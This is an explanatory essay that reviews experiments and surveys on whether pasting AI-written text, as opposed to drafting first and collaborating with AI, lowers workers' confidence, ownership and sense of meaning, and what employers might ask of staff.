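In a contrast effect, unaided work that felt fine before feels worse after using AI. Liu and colleagues compare this to the way people get used to an improvement in their lives until it seems normal. They think the effect could reinforce itself, since the harder unaided work seems, the more tempting it becomes to use AI again.

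The contrast with an easier first task explains the lower enjoyment well. It is less clear why fifteen dull minutes would make people dislike the text they wrote, unless their bad mood also lowered their rating of it. Researchers could test whether AI itself matters by having some people first submit a message written by a colleague. If those people were then as dissatisfied with their own second message as people who had used AI, the ease of the first task would be enough to explain the drop.

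**Dislike of renewed effort** is close to Yin's view that easy AI use makes an employee "reluctant to do the task manually". Reluctance should affect what people do as well as how they feel, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues give some evidence that it does. In the second experiment, where the overall difference in skipping was not significant, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% in the group without AI and 5% among those who had asked for hints. This resembles the difference between Carmen and Owen, except that these people chose how to use the AI.

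If Carmen made less effort, her message may be worse than Ruth's, and she would be right to like it less. Researchers could check this by fixing the working time, as Noy and Zhang did for a fifth of their participants, who had to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. If Carmen's group were still less satisfied under that rule, stopping early could not be the reason, although they could still have been idle for part of the 15 minutes.

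**A fair judgment** would mean that Carmen had seen a better message and now held her own to a higher standard. She could well be right that the AI's message was better, since graders in Noy and Zhang's experiment gave higher marks to texts from people who could use ChatGPT. The same experiment suggests that such comparisons don't make everyone dissatisfied with their own work. The researchers showed some of the ChatGPT group the text they had written without it for the first task and let them use ChatGPT to change it. According to the later version of the paper, 19% replaced their text and 17% edited it. Nearly two thirds left it alone, though some of them may have just wanted to finish.

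Blind grading of the second messages would help to separate these explanations, as well as to interpret the confidence ratings. If Carmen's messages got lower grades than Ruth's, lack of effort would be a likely cause of her group's dissatisfaction. If the grades were equal, researchers could ask people in Carmen's group to rate other people's messages too. Someone whose standards had risen would also rate Ruth's message harshly, whereas someone who had lost confidence would be harsh only about her own.

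### The earlier experiments on motivation and boredom

Wu, Liu and colleagues had already looked for a drop after AI help in four online experiments with 3,562 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*). After each task, participants rated their sense of control, intrinsic motivation and boredom.

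The researchers describe the results in an article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *Research*. People did better work on the first task with AI. For example, they wrote longer, more analytical performance reviews and warmer emails. When they then did a different task without AI, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Their sense of control, which AI had lowered, went back up.

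People's interest did not return when they got control back, which suggests that losing control to AI was not the only reason they had lost interest.

Wu and colleagues suggest that AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating, and that the contrast makes solo work boring. But working alone again also brings those parts back, so if they make work interesting, the second task should have been more interesting than the first. The explanation works better if people feel the loss of ease more strongly than the return of the challenge, at least for the first few minutes.

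The experiments used different orders of work, which Gülen (2025), in *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?*, lists:

- *Alone, then alone.* Motivation and boredom stayed fairly steady in people who never had AI. This rules out the possibility that anyone doing two writing tasks in a row simply gets bored.
- *AI, then alone.* This is the order in which motivation fell and boredom rose.
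- *Alone, then AI.* Only the last experiment included this order. People's sense of control fell, whereas it had risen in those who gave up AI. The effect on control therefore depends on the direction of the change, and a change of method alone can't explain it.
- *AI, then AI.* This order, also from the last experiment, can help show whether people have to lose AI before their motivation falls, or whether it falls anyway as they keep using it. Gülen gives no separate result for it.

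Motivation also fell among people who moved from working alone to working with AI. This doesn't fit the contrast explanation, which predicts that moving to an easier method should be a relief. Perhaps any switch is slightly off-putting, or perhaps AI lowers motivation in one way when it is introduced and in another when it is taken away. Gülen's article is short and gives no figures for this order, so it isn't strong enough evidence to reject the contrast explanation.

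Independent judges also scored the texts, and people who had used AI first did no better on their second, unaided task than people who had never used it. In some cases they did slightly worse. If the same was true in the Penn State experiment, Carmen's second message was probably about as good as Ruth's. Any difference in quality would then be too small to explain a 21% gap in satisfaction, and a higher standard or a spillover from the duller experience would be more likely causes.

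### What the newer study adds

The 11% is a fall from one task to the next, which can be harmless if AI had raised the rating to begin with, because people may only be returning to normal. The 21% is a gap below people who never used AI, so it can't be a return to normal in that sense.

The newer experiment also separates two ways of using AI, while Wu and colleagues tested AI help in general. Some of their participants may have done little more than paste the AI's output, as many did in Noy and Zhang's experiment, although Wu and colleagues call it collaboration. Their averages could therefore combine a large drop among people who worked like Carmen with a small one among people who worked like Owen.

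Owen's group did not have the same drop in satisfaction. This fits the explanations based on contrast and effort, because Owen had already written a draft in the first task and the second task was not much harder. As with confidence, the result fits less well with the explanation that people compared their own writing with the AI's, though Owen may have seen less of a difference if the AI only tidied up his draft.

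Penn State gives no satisfaction rating for Owen's group after the first task. The group may have been very pleased with the polished text and stayed pleased with the next one, or it may never have been unusually pleased and so had less satisfaction to lose. The newer study did not report on boredom, so it is also unclear whether working like Owen would prevent the boredom that Wu and colleagues found.

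## From a half-hour experiment to working life

People in Carmen's group pasted one message and then wrote another. From this, Penn State concludes that passive use can make employees find their work meaningless, and HR Dive told its readers that it may reduce ownership and meaningfulness "on the job". Neither spells out how a session of 20 to 30 minutes supports a claim about jobs. The argument probably goes like this:

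1. Pasting caused the lower ratings in the experiment.
2. The effect lasts.
3. Workers who choose to paste react in the same way as participants who had to.
4. The effects of repeated pasting add up.
5. Therefore, passive use makes people's jobs feel less meaningful.

The conclusion also assumes that a job loses meaning when some of its tasks do, which isn't true of every job.

### Did pasting cause the lower ratings?

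This is the best-supported step because participants were randomly assigned to paste or write. Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues also found lower meaning and ownership among people who did a task with AI. The study didn't measure confidence before the first task, so we can't tell whether Carmen's group lost confidence or Ruth's group gained it, but either way the difference between pasting and writing would be the cause.

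Participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Psychologists call the hints that give away a study's purpose *demand characteristics*. Carmen, for example, is told to paste in AI text and then asked how confident she is that she could do the task without AI. She may well guess that the researchers think AI is bad for people, and answer accordingly.

But in that case she would probably have given lower ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction too, and her group rated both higher than Ruth's group did. This reply is good but not conclusive, because many people already believe that using AI is pleasant but a bit hollow, and someone who guessed that this was the hypothesis would have given the same mixture of answers. Researchers can check by asking people at the end what they thought the study was about, then seeing whether the effect remains among those who had no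 idea.

The ratings are also self-reports, which is reasonable for feelings, since nobody else can observe how meaningful Carmen finds her work. It is less clear whether a rating given a minute after a task predicts anything she does later. The experiments on personal goals and on slogans recorded people's actions as well as their feelings. The researchers could have done the same here by offering everyone a third task and letting them choose whether to write it themselves or paste in AI output.

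### How long does the effect last?

The experiment lasted half an hour, so its results can't distinguish an effect that fades within hours from one that lasts a year. They therefore don't establish Penn State's suggestion that the losses of confidence and meaning "cannot be easily undone".

The university's wording has some support. Carmen's group wrote a second message without help, the obvious remedy for people who have come to doubt that they can, and still didn't catch up with Ruth's group. But Ruth's group wrote a second message too, so Carmen's group may have gained confidence and stayed behind anyway. The study didn't test whether three unaided messages, or a night's sleep, would close the gap.

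Part of the carry-over could also come from the questionnaire. Participants answered the same questions twice within minutes, and people like to be consistent. If Carmen rated her confidence a 4 the first time, she may have given it a 4 again without much thought. Her group didn't repeat all their answers, because their ratings of enjoyment and satisfaction fell sharply. But those questions were about a new task and a new text, while the confidence question was about Carmen herself, so she had less reason to reconsider her answer.

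Asking the same people again a week later would help with both problems, and Noy and Zhang's follow-ups show this is feasible in online research.

### Having to paste and choosing to paste

The researchers told Carmen to paste, and the order may have caused some of the harm by taking away her autonomy. If she had decided for herself that the holiday message wasn't worth 15 minutes, pasting might have felt like good judgment.

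On the other hand, the researchers gave everyone instructions. Owen also had to follow a fixed procedure, and his group's ratings were close to those of Ruth's group, so being told how to work is not enough to lower the ratings. Writers in the experiment by Zhang, Bu and Dhillon felt less ownership even though they were free to ignore every AI suggestion. Still, Carmen's instructions left her nothing to decide about the text, while Owen had a whole draft to write. The experiment can't separate the effect of contributing nothing from the effect of having no choice about it.

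A second problem, which would remain even if the order to paste did no harm itself, is that random assignment makes some people paste who would never do so at work. Suppose that half of all professionals lose a full point of meaningfulness when they paste and the other half lose nothing. The experiment would find an average loss of half a point. But if those who lose meaningfulness avoid pasting at work, the workers who do paste lose nothing.

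The experiment could also understate the harm. Someone who chooses to paste can't blame a researcher for it, and may feel lazy or guilty when Carmen had no reason to. To find out, researchers could ask people which way of working they would prefer and then assign them at random anyway. The effect on those who would have chosen to paste matters most for working life.

Workers aren't entirely free to choose whether they use AI either. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries and found that people were much more likely to use AI if their employer encouraged it or provided the tools. Differences in encouragement could statistically account for nearly all of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. This makes the experiment somewhat more realistic, though encouraging people to use AI is much weaker than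 ordering them to paste its output.

Employers and job descriptions probably don't fully explain how people use AI at work. A separate study, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), found substantial differences in AI use among people doing very similar work. If these differences partly reflect what people like and are good at, the workers who paste AI output are not a random sample of those who could.

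### What the follow-up survey adds

The researchers' follow-up survey of 270 people helps with some of this. It asked about real tasks, where people usually have at least some say in how they use AI. As in the experiment, passive users reported less meaning and ownership than others, which makes it less likely that the experiment's results came from its artificial set-up.

But people may paste the tasks they already find meaningless, and this alone can produce a large gap in ratings between pasted tasks and the rest. Suppose a survey covers 100 routine forms and 100 letters to clients. People rate every form 3 out of 7 for meaningfulness and every letter 6, however they produce them. If they paste 80 of the forms but only 20 of the letters, the pasted tasks average 3.6 and the others 5.4.

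| | Forms (rated 3) | Letters (rated 6) | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pasted | 80 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Not pasted | 20 | 80 | 5.4 |

The pasted tasks score a third lower, even though pasting had no effect. In this example, researchers could correct for this by comparing forms with forms and letters with letters. Real tasks are harder to sort, because two letters to clients may look alike to a researcher even though the writer cares about one and pastes the other.

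A stronger study would follow the same people for several weeks as they do real tasks for a real boss, with the days on which they may paste chosen at random. Researchers could then compare each person's pasting days with their other days.

### From one pasted message to hundreds

Writing for Brookings, Nikolova and her co-authors suggested that even small effects "could add up" if workers often see AI output. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they tested only one short task.

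The effects can't simply add up. If Ruth's group averaged 5.5 for meaningfulness and each pasted message took off another half point, Carmen would fall below the bottom of the scale after ten messages. Any build-up has to level off, but it could do so after the second message or the two hundredth.

Confidence is the rating most likely to keep falling. A person who pastes every message from an AI for a year gets no writing practice and has no recent successes to remember. Their writing may also get worse, in which case their lower confidence would be partly accurate.

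With longer use of AI, work could come to feel more or less meaningful than it did in the experiment. Seeing AI write a good message in seconds may be discouraging the first time and unremarkable by the hundredth. Few accountants today feel less useful because a spreadsheet does the adding up. But accountants had other skilled work to turn to, and someone whose job is mostly writing may not.

People may also change what they do. Someone who dislikes the feeling of pasting can start writing drafts again, and someone who enjoys the saved time can spend it on work they care about more. In both cases, a year of AI use would look very different from pasting a message several hundred times. Most people who use AI at work also don't repeat the experience every day. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 24% of them had used it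 every day in the previous week, and 30% hadn't used it at all.

### National surveys in Germany and Finland

If the whole argument were right and passive use were common, workers who use AI should on average be less happy with their jobs than workers who don't. Researchers can check for this with large surveys, which can't show cause as an experiment can but cover real jobs over much longer periods.

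*AI and Workers' Wellbeing* (Giuntella, Stella and König, 2025) found no evidence that exposure to AI had harmed the mental health or well-being of workers in Germany. Exposure was based on occupation, so a translator may count as highly exposed because AI can do much of a translator's work, even if that translator has never used it. When the researchers looked instead at people's own reports of using AI tools, they found signs of lower satisfaction with life and work. Nikolova and colleagues describe this reduction as small.

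The self-reports are more directly relevant, since a person can't paste AI text without using AI. But they are also more prone to selection bias, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

The German study provides little evidence about pasting. It used two decades of data, as The Debrief's *The Worst-Case Scenarios Are Not Inevitable* reports, so nearly all of it must predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers also left out people who had started work after 2010, which excluded most younger workers. An earlier version of the study, which the labour research institute IZA featured in 2023, had reported lower life satisfaction among exposed workers. The result changed between versions, so it deserves some caution.

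In *AI and Worker Well-Being*, Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) used a nationally representative 2023 survey that asked 5,742 employees in Finland directly about their own AI use. After accounting for occupation, education, health and similar factors, they found no statistically significant difference in job satisfaction between AI users and people in workplaces without AI. AI users scored 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale before these adjustments and 0.05 points higher after them. The adjustments matter because managers and professionals use AI more than builders or drivers do, and their jobs differ in many other ways. The researchers also found no systematic link between job satisfaction and how essential AI was to a person's work.

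The standard error of that last difference was 0.045, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly

0.053 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or −0.04 to 0.14

The survey therefore makes it unlikely that AI users were much less satisfied than similar people without AI. A small difference is still quite possible, as is a large one among a minority of users.

Bryson and colleagues also measured *work engagement*, or how energetic and enthusiastic people feel about their work. It was slightly higher among AI users, by 0.12 standard deviations, and higher by 0.36 among those who fully agreed that AI was essential to their work. Only 99 people were in this group, and they may have been enthusiastic about their work before they used AI, since keen employees often try new tools first.

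Only about 9% of Finnish employees used AI themselves at the time, and the question covered speech recognition and machine translation as well as chatbots. The researchers warn that with so few users, links between AI use and well-being are hard to detect.

Neither study asked how meaningful people found their work, and satisfaction is an imperfect substitute. Carmen's group enjoyed the first task more while finding it less meaningful. If the same happens in a job, the two changes could cancel out, and a worker could report the same satisfaction as before with a job that means less to them.

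The Finnish data suggest one way AI could affect a whole job. Yin says that people who watch AI do their task well come to feel that it could replace them. In Finland, 15.5% of AI users saw a threat of technology replacing their work, compared with 5.4% of people in workplaces without AI. People who saw this threat were less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not they used AI. But AI users tend to work in occupations where the threat is more realistic, so using AI may not be what worried them.

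### Surveys in which AI users do better

Some surveys of AI users suggest the opposite of Penn State's headline. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 360 Chinese employees three times, two weeks apart. They asked first how often people used AI, then how meaningful and engaging they found their work, and finally about their well-being at work. People who used AI more often went on to report more meaningful work and better well-being. Each extra point on the five-point scale for AI use was associated with 0.21 more points for meaningfulness and 0.12 more for well-being.

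The three rounds provide only limited evidence of cause, because the researchers measured well-being once and couldn't observe whether it rose. Contented employees may have used AI more from the beginning. The participants were also volunteers from an online platform, mostly in information technology and finance, who already worked with AI regularly.

One of the published tables seems to contradict the main result, with a negative correlation of −0.178 between AI use and well-being. Two of the table's labels were probably swapped, because the average given for well-being doesn't match the one implied by the regressions, but the average in the next row does. The correct correlation would then be 0.137, which is positive but weak. Differences in AI use would account for only about 2% of the differences in well-being.

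More importantly for Carmen, the survey measured how often people used AI, not what they did with it. Someone who pastes 20 messages a day and someone who has AI polish 20 drafts would get the same score. The researchers found larger benefits among people with higher scores for "human–AI collaboration", but this doesn't necessarily favour Owen's method. The questions were about whether AI took part in a person's decisions and problem-solving, so Carmen could truthfully give a high rating because AI had solved her whole problem.

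Sun, Hu and Su (2026), in *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age*, likewise found that Chinese knowledge workers who collaborated more with AI reported more meaningful work and more confidence in their creativity. The researchers recruited the 516 respondents by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to people they know, so AI enthusiasts may have brought in other enthusiasts.

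A survey of 279 Chinese employees comes closer to the distinction between Carmen and Owen. Liu and Li (2025), in *Examining the Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Usage on Work Engagement*, asked how far AI had taken over the core features of people's work, such as their autonomy and the work's significance. In general, people who used AI more felt less alienated from their work. But where AI had taken over much of that core, people who used it more felt more alienated. This survey also measures volunteers' feelings, but it suggests how a harmful kind of AI use could exist alongside a positive average.

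Other studies report small and mixed results. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* covers employed adults in the United States in 2026. Those who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with their lives, by 0.11 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation in the number of tasks. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* reports a weak link in the opposite direction among more than 8,000 employees in the European Union. However, it counted software that allocates work and tracks employees as exposure to AI, and being tracked by software is hardly comparable to having AI write a message.

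### Why a real effect could be invisible

Even if pasting makes work less meaningful, national averages probably wouldn't show it yet. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but Bick and colleagues estimate that it took up only 5.2% of all work hours. The share was lower in the six European countries.

Suppose that a fifth of those hours go on passive use and that work done in this way feels 10% less meaningful. If the meaning of a job is the average over its hours, the loss for the country as a whole is

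0.052 × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. On an average rating of 5.5 out of 7, this is less than 0.01 points. Even if every hour of AI use were passive, the loss would be about 0.03 points. A survey of 5,000 people would have a margin of error of about the same size, assuming a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so it would probably miss the effect.

Comparing AI users with other workers, as the Finnish study did, helps only a little. American users spend about 12% of their hours on AI if they work as long as everyone else. On the same assumptions, their ratings would be 0.24% lower, or about 0.01 points on a five-point scale with an average of 4. That is much smaller than the Finnish comparison's margin of error, which was about 0.09 points.

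The estimate of 5.2% is rough. Bick and colleagues asked people how many days they had used AI and for about how long, and counted "more than 4 hours" a day as exactly four. People may also forget AI that is built into other software. Hours are also a poor measure of pasting, since a message that takes Carmen a minute to paste might have taken 15 to write. But American workers reported saving time equal to only 2.3% of all work hours. Adding this to the 5.2% gives 7.5%, which is still a small share.

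Some tasks may also contribute more to the meaning of a job than their share of the hours suggests. A press officer who pastes in AI-written speeches may lose most of what she valued in her work, even if the speeches took up only one morning a week. Lower confidence might spread to tasks she still does herself, as it did in the second round of the experiment.

Some people's work could become noticeably less meaningful even if the national average barely fell. If one worker in 50 spent half their working time pasting AI output, and this work felt 10% less meaningful, their jobs would feel 5% less meaningful while the national average fell by the same 0.1%. But the average would also barely change if pasting did no harm, so a nearly unchanged average isn't evidence that some workers are being harmed.

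Rising AI use should make an effect easier to find. A European Central Bank survey of 11 euro area countries, reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), found that the share of workers using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. It would help more to ask people how often they submit AI text unchanged than to wait for that share to grow, because researchers could then compare people who often do this with colleagues who use AI just as much in other ways.

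## Whether employers should ask for collaborative use

In the Penn State release, Yin advises companies to "do more than just ask employees to use AI to maximize their productivity". She thinks a general push to use AI may encourage passive use, because pasting saves time in the short run, and that passive use wastes employees' skills. She doesn't say what companies should ask for instead, but Owen's way of working is the obvious candidate, since his group's ratings were close to those of people who wrote without AI.

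Pushing staff simply to use AI more can produce use of little value. In *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees did just enough to reach the target, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company halved the target, queries fell by 30%, and these empty queries made up about 90% of the fall. Sales staff sold 7% more after the change. Gong and colleagues counted queries rather than pasted texts, so their findings support Yin's doubts about simply telling staff to use AI, but not her prediction that staff will paste. Costs are another reason employers are reconsidering such pushes, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026).

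Asking for collaborative use makes business sense only if employees still save enough time with AI, produce texts that are at least as good, and keep working that way unsupervised. Yin's experiment measured feelings, and Penn State reports neither working times nor grades.

### How much time collaborative use can save

In the 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, people without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes over the second task, while the group that could use it took 17. Before anyone had ChatGPT, participants spent about a quarter of their time on ideas, half on a rough draft and a quarter on editing. Owen still has to do the thinking and the drafting, which would take him

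27 × (0.25 + 0.50) ≈ 20 minutes

He then has to read the AI tool's changes, so he saves at most about 7 minutes, while Carmen might finish in two or three. This estimate is rough, since someone who knows that AI will tidy up the draft may write it faster.

People who use AI carefully may save even less time. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, participants could earn rewards for original or well-made writing. Those with an AI assistant wrote for an average of 18.6 minutes, about 10% less than the 20.6 minutes for those without one. Reading, judging and revising the AI's suggestions probably took up much of the time they would otherwise have saved.

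### Three ways to write a story with ChatGPT

Hosanagar and Ahn compared several divisions of labour directly in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, published in November 2026. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a second day. Chance decided which of three designs each student followed on the second day:

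- *Human Confirmation.* The AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited. Students approved or rejected the results, and the researchers told them not to add ideas.
- *Human Creativity.* Students worked out the idea and the outline without AI. The AI then drafted and edited, and students approved or rejected the text.
- *Copilot.* Students and the AI worked together at every stage.

Human Confirmation is close to what Carmen did. None of the designs matches Owen's method, because none required students to write the draft themselves.

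Students reported spending 36% less time on the second story, which they wrote with AI, than on the first, which they wrote without it. Letting the AI lead was not significantly quicker than working with it throughout. The 36% may overstate how much time AI saved, because students had some practice by the second day.

Two fellow students and two outside raters scored each story from 1 to 7. Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much scores changed from the first day to the second. The change in overall quality was 0.43 points lower under Human Confirmation than under Copilot (p = 0.007). The gap between Human Confirmation and Human Creativity was 0.27 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.079).

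On the second day, students under Human Confirmation were also less satisfied with the writing process than the other two groups. Their rating of how much flexibility it gave them fell from 5.10 to 4.31 out of 7. But when the researchers compared the groups' changes in satisfaction, as they had for quality, the differences were not statistically significant. The second-day comparison is still fair because students were randomly assigned to groups, but the evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the evidence on quality.

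Carmen's group, by contrast, enjoyed pasting and liked the result. One likely reason is that a story gives people more to say than a notice about holidays does. A notice mostly has to be correct and clear, and few people mind if it resembles everyone else's. The students were writing for course credit, so the results may not apply to paid work.

The biggest limitation is probably the old model, ChatGPT 3.5. Students complained that it wrote flat, generic stories and had trouble following complex instructions. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, so the loss of quality under Human Confirmation might shrink or disappear. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to last longer because they think people will still want a say in creative work. That is plausible, but they tested only one model.

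### Whether people still improve the text

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people did not improve on ChatGPT's raw output even when they could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. People who worked for longer after pasting in the output did not get better grades either. These results count against Dina's method of editing an AI draft, at least on short tasks. It is less clear what they mean for Owen, who writes first.

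*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that people revising scientific abstracts made about 300 small edits per session on average without improving the final quality. Their edits helped most in weak passages, which should become rarer as models improve.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested 13 models with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7. Stronger models produced better work on their own, but people who used them did not produce better work than people who used weaker ones. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the result seems good enough. If both trends continue, a strong enough model will do better work alone than with a person's help.

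*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments. Where people were better than AI at a task, the two together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Writing may be a partial exception, since *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) notes that combining people and AI did produce gains in tasks where people create content.

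Most of these experiments probably underestimate what an employee can add, however, because the researchers put the necessary facts into the task. Carmen knows things about her company that no model can infer, such as who has already booked a holiday under the old rules. When Noy and Zhang contacted their participants two weeks later, those who weren't using ChatGPT at work mostly said that it lacked this sort of information. An AI tool with access to the company's files would have more of this information, but probably not what staff had said in conversation.

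The pooled experiments in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) also suggest that people and AI do better together when they handle different parts of a task. For better work, an employer might ask Carmen to supply the facts, have the AI write the sentences, and then check the result herself. Checking still takes skill. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners describing videos for blind viewers took less than half as long when they started from good AI drafts, but they could miss subtle mistakes.

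The argument for having Owen write the whole first draft therefore depends increasingly on what it does for Owen, rather than for the text.

### Drafting first, outlining and longer prompts

The evidence on feelings is strongest for drafting first. It comes from Owen's group and from the earlier experiment in which people felt more ownership if they had to think before using AI. Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), who used an AI tool to write supportive messages to people with mental health problems, gave similar accounts. One felt most ownership when writing a reply first and then using the tool to strengthen it. Another had mostly edited the AI's text and would have preferred to write something first. However, these comments come from only a few people and concern unusually personal messages. Drafting first is also the slowest of the three practices.

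Having people supply the ideas and outline while AI writes the text is a compromise. Under the Human Creativity design, students reported spending about the same total time as under the other designs, and their stories varied more than those of the other two AI groups. But some missed their own style in the AI's draft, and one wrote that "it just didn't have my voice". An HR manager is less likely to miss her voice in a notice about holiday rules, so she could list the new rules and the exceptions in five bullet points and have AI write the rest.

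A longer prompt is another way to put more of oneself into the text. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people each write one short story of 150 to 200 words and have GPT-3.5 write three more of the same length from prompts of different lengths. The last column rescales the averages so that the three-word prompt is 0% and writing alone is 100%.

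| What the person wrote | Ownership (1 to 7) | Minutes spent writing | Lost ownership recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-word prompt | 1.80 | 5.3 | 0% |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 3.9 | 47% |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 8.4 | 62% |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 9.5 | 100% |

The average time for three-word prompts is probably so high because a few people spent very long on them. A prompt of 50 to 100 words seems to offer the best trade-off between ownership and time. It recovered nearly half of the lost ownership in about 40% of the time it took to write the story. Prompts as long as the story took almost as much time as writing it. In a second experiment with 34 people, prompts of up to 250 words brought no further gain.

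Joshi and Vogel had forced people to write prompts of these lengths, which few employees would tolerate for long. Their follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tested a gentler method with 29 people. To send a short prompt, they had to hold down the button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down many times. The median prompt grew from 15 words with an ordinary button to 35 with the held button and 49 with the slider. Median ownership rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 and 47.5, respectively, but people also found the work more effortful and frustrating. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice could explain some of the rise.

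In a second experiment with another 30 people, the researchers added AI suggestions for expanding the prompt. Prompts in the delay and slider conditions became over 100 words longer than in the first experiment, but ownership was not significantly higher. Across both experiments, ownership was more closely related to how mentally demanding people found the task than to how many words they wrote. A company that set a minimum prompt length might therefore get padded prompts, much as the medical device company got empty queries.

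### Directing an analysis without writing it

An employer could also choose software that guides people through a task and lets them decide what the AI does. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on a type of professional analysis, preparing for a negotiation. The 800 participants had 15 minutes to study 15 documents about getting food into a refugee camp controlled by a militia, then answered questions about both sides' aims, the main conflicts and a possible deal.

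The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four set-ups:

- *No AI.* People had the documents and a notepad.
- *Chatbot.* They could also ask an AI chatbot about the documents.
- *Ready-made analysis.* They had the chatbot and an analysis that AI had already written, arranged under headings that professional negotiators use.
- *User-directed analysis.* The same headings started empty. The AI filled them in as people asked it questions, and people could accept or reject its later changes.

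Two experienced negotiators listed the points that good preparation should cover, and an AI model checked how many each person's answers included. People with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more than people without it. The two groups with professional headings covered 2.36 points more than the chatbot group. People who directed the analysis covered 3.19 points more than those who received it ready-made, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). They also rated the preparation slightly less effortful (6.17 out of 7, compared with 6.55).

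These results favour involving the user, but the ownership ratings don't. Ownership was 0.42 standard deviations lower with AI than without it, and people who directed the analysis felt no more ownership than those who simply received it. Yet all four groups felt about equally in control, with averages between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7. Pierce and colleagues had expected control to create a feeling of ownership. Here, people seem to have directed the analysis without feeling that it was theirs, because the AI had written it. Owen's group may have kept its sense of ownership because people had written something, rather than because they were in charge.

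Fewer than half of the 1,712 people who started the experiment finished it and met the criteria for inclusion. The share who finished differed between the groups, which could have distorted the comparisons. The researchers didn't seek out professional negotiators, and because everyone had the same 15 minutes, the results don't show which set-up would save time. Only 2.4% of messages to the AI asked it to check, correct or justify a claim, which should worry employers who count on staff to check AI's work.

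### Whether staff would keep it up

A rule that staff must draft first would be hard to enforce. A manager usually sees only the finished text, so someone in a hurry can paste an AI message and claim to have drafted it. The writing experiments lasted one or two sessions, and researchers set the rules, so they don't show what people would do after a month.

Requiring a particular method can fail, as it did in a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Farach and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, had 388 employees work in pairs to write a plan for using AI. Half of the pairs had to discuss the plan in a video call and then have Microsoft's Copilot draft it from the transcript. The others could work as they liked. The pairs with the required method produced fewer documents, and their documents were worse.

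Of the 165 people the researchers could classify, only 37 followed the required method by meeting their partner online and using Copilot together. Another 51 met but didn't use Copilot together, and 77 couldn't meet online. The method also had AI write the draft, so its poor results aren't evidence against Owen's approach. Everyone assigned the method worked in the afternoon and everyone else in the morning, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the method. Still, an employer who plans to prescribe a way of working should first find out whether staff can follow it on an ordinary day.

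The same experiment included training that encouraged people to treat AI as a "thought partner" and go back and forth with it. The training was associated with higher quality among the best documents, though the same problem with the time of day applies. Training at least leaves people free to choose a method that suits the task.

### The case for speed

Carmen may not want to feel that a holiday notice is hers. People can reasonably care about some texts and just want others finished. In an experiment with emails, proposals and cover letters, Zhang and colleagues found that AI help reduced people's workload and their sense of ownership, while quality stayed broadly similar. For a tedious text, many people would happily accept less ownership in return for less work. Joshi and Vogel cite a study in which participants were willing to give up some of their pay to get AI's help. Hosanagar and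 Ahn also accept that Human Confirmation may suit routine, repetitive tasks that give people no personal satisfaction.

The time at stake can be considerable. Suppose Carmen sends ten routine notices a week, and each takes 20 minutes if she drafts it first or 5 if she has AI write it and checks the facts. The difference is

10 × (20 − 5) = 150 minutes

a week. If her manager fills that time with 30 more notices, Carmen gains nothing, and the case for speed is then only the employer's.

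The strongest reply is that pasting one text may affect how people feel about the next. Carmen's group was still less confident after writing a second message by hand, so pasting dull notices could make her less confident when she writes a difficult letter to an employee. The risk is probably greatest for trainees, who have less experience and may need practice on dull notices before they can write difficult letters.

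A sensible employer would therefore ask for collaborative use only for some tasks. For routine texts, it could let staff choose their method as long as someone checks the facts. It could ask for a person's own outline or draft when that person will have to defend the text, carry out what it proposes, or write something similar without AI. A company that isn't sure which tasks should require this could randomly assign some teams to write their own drafts before using AI for a few weeks, then compare all the teams' working times, the quality of their texts and how they feel about the work.
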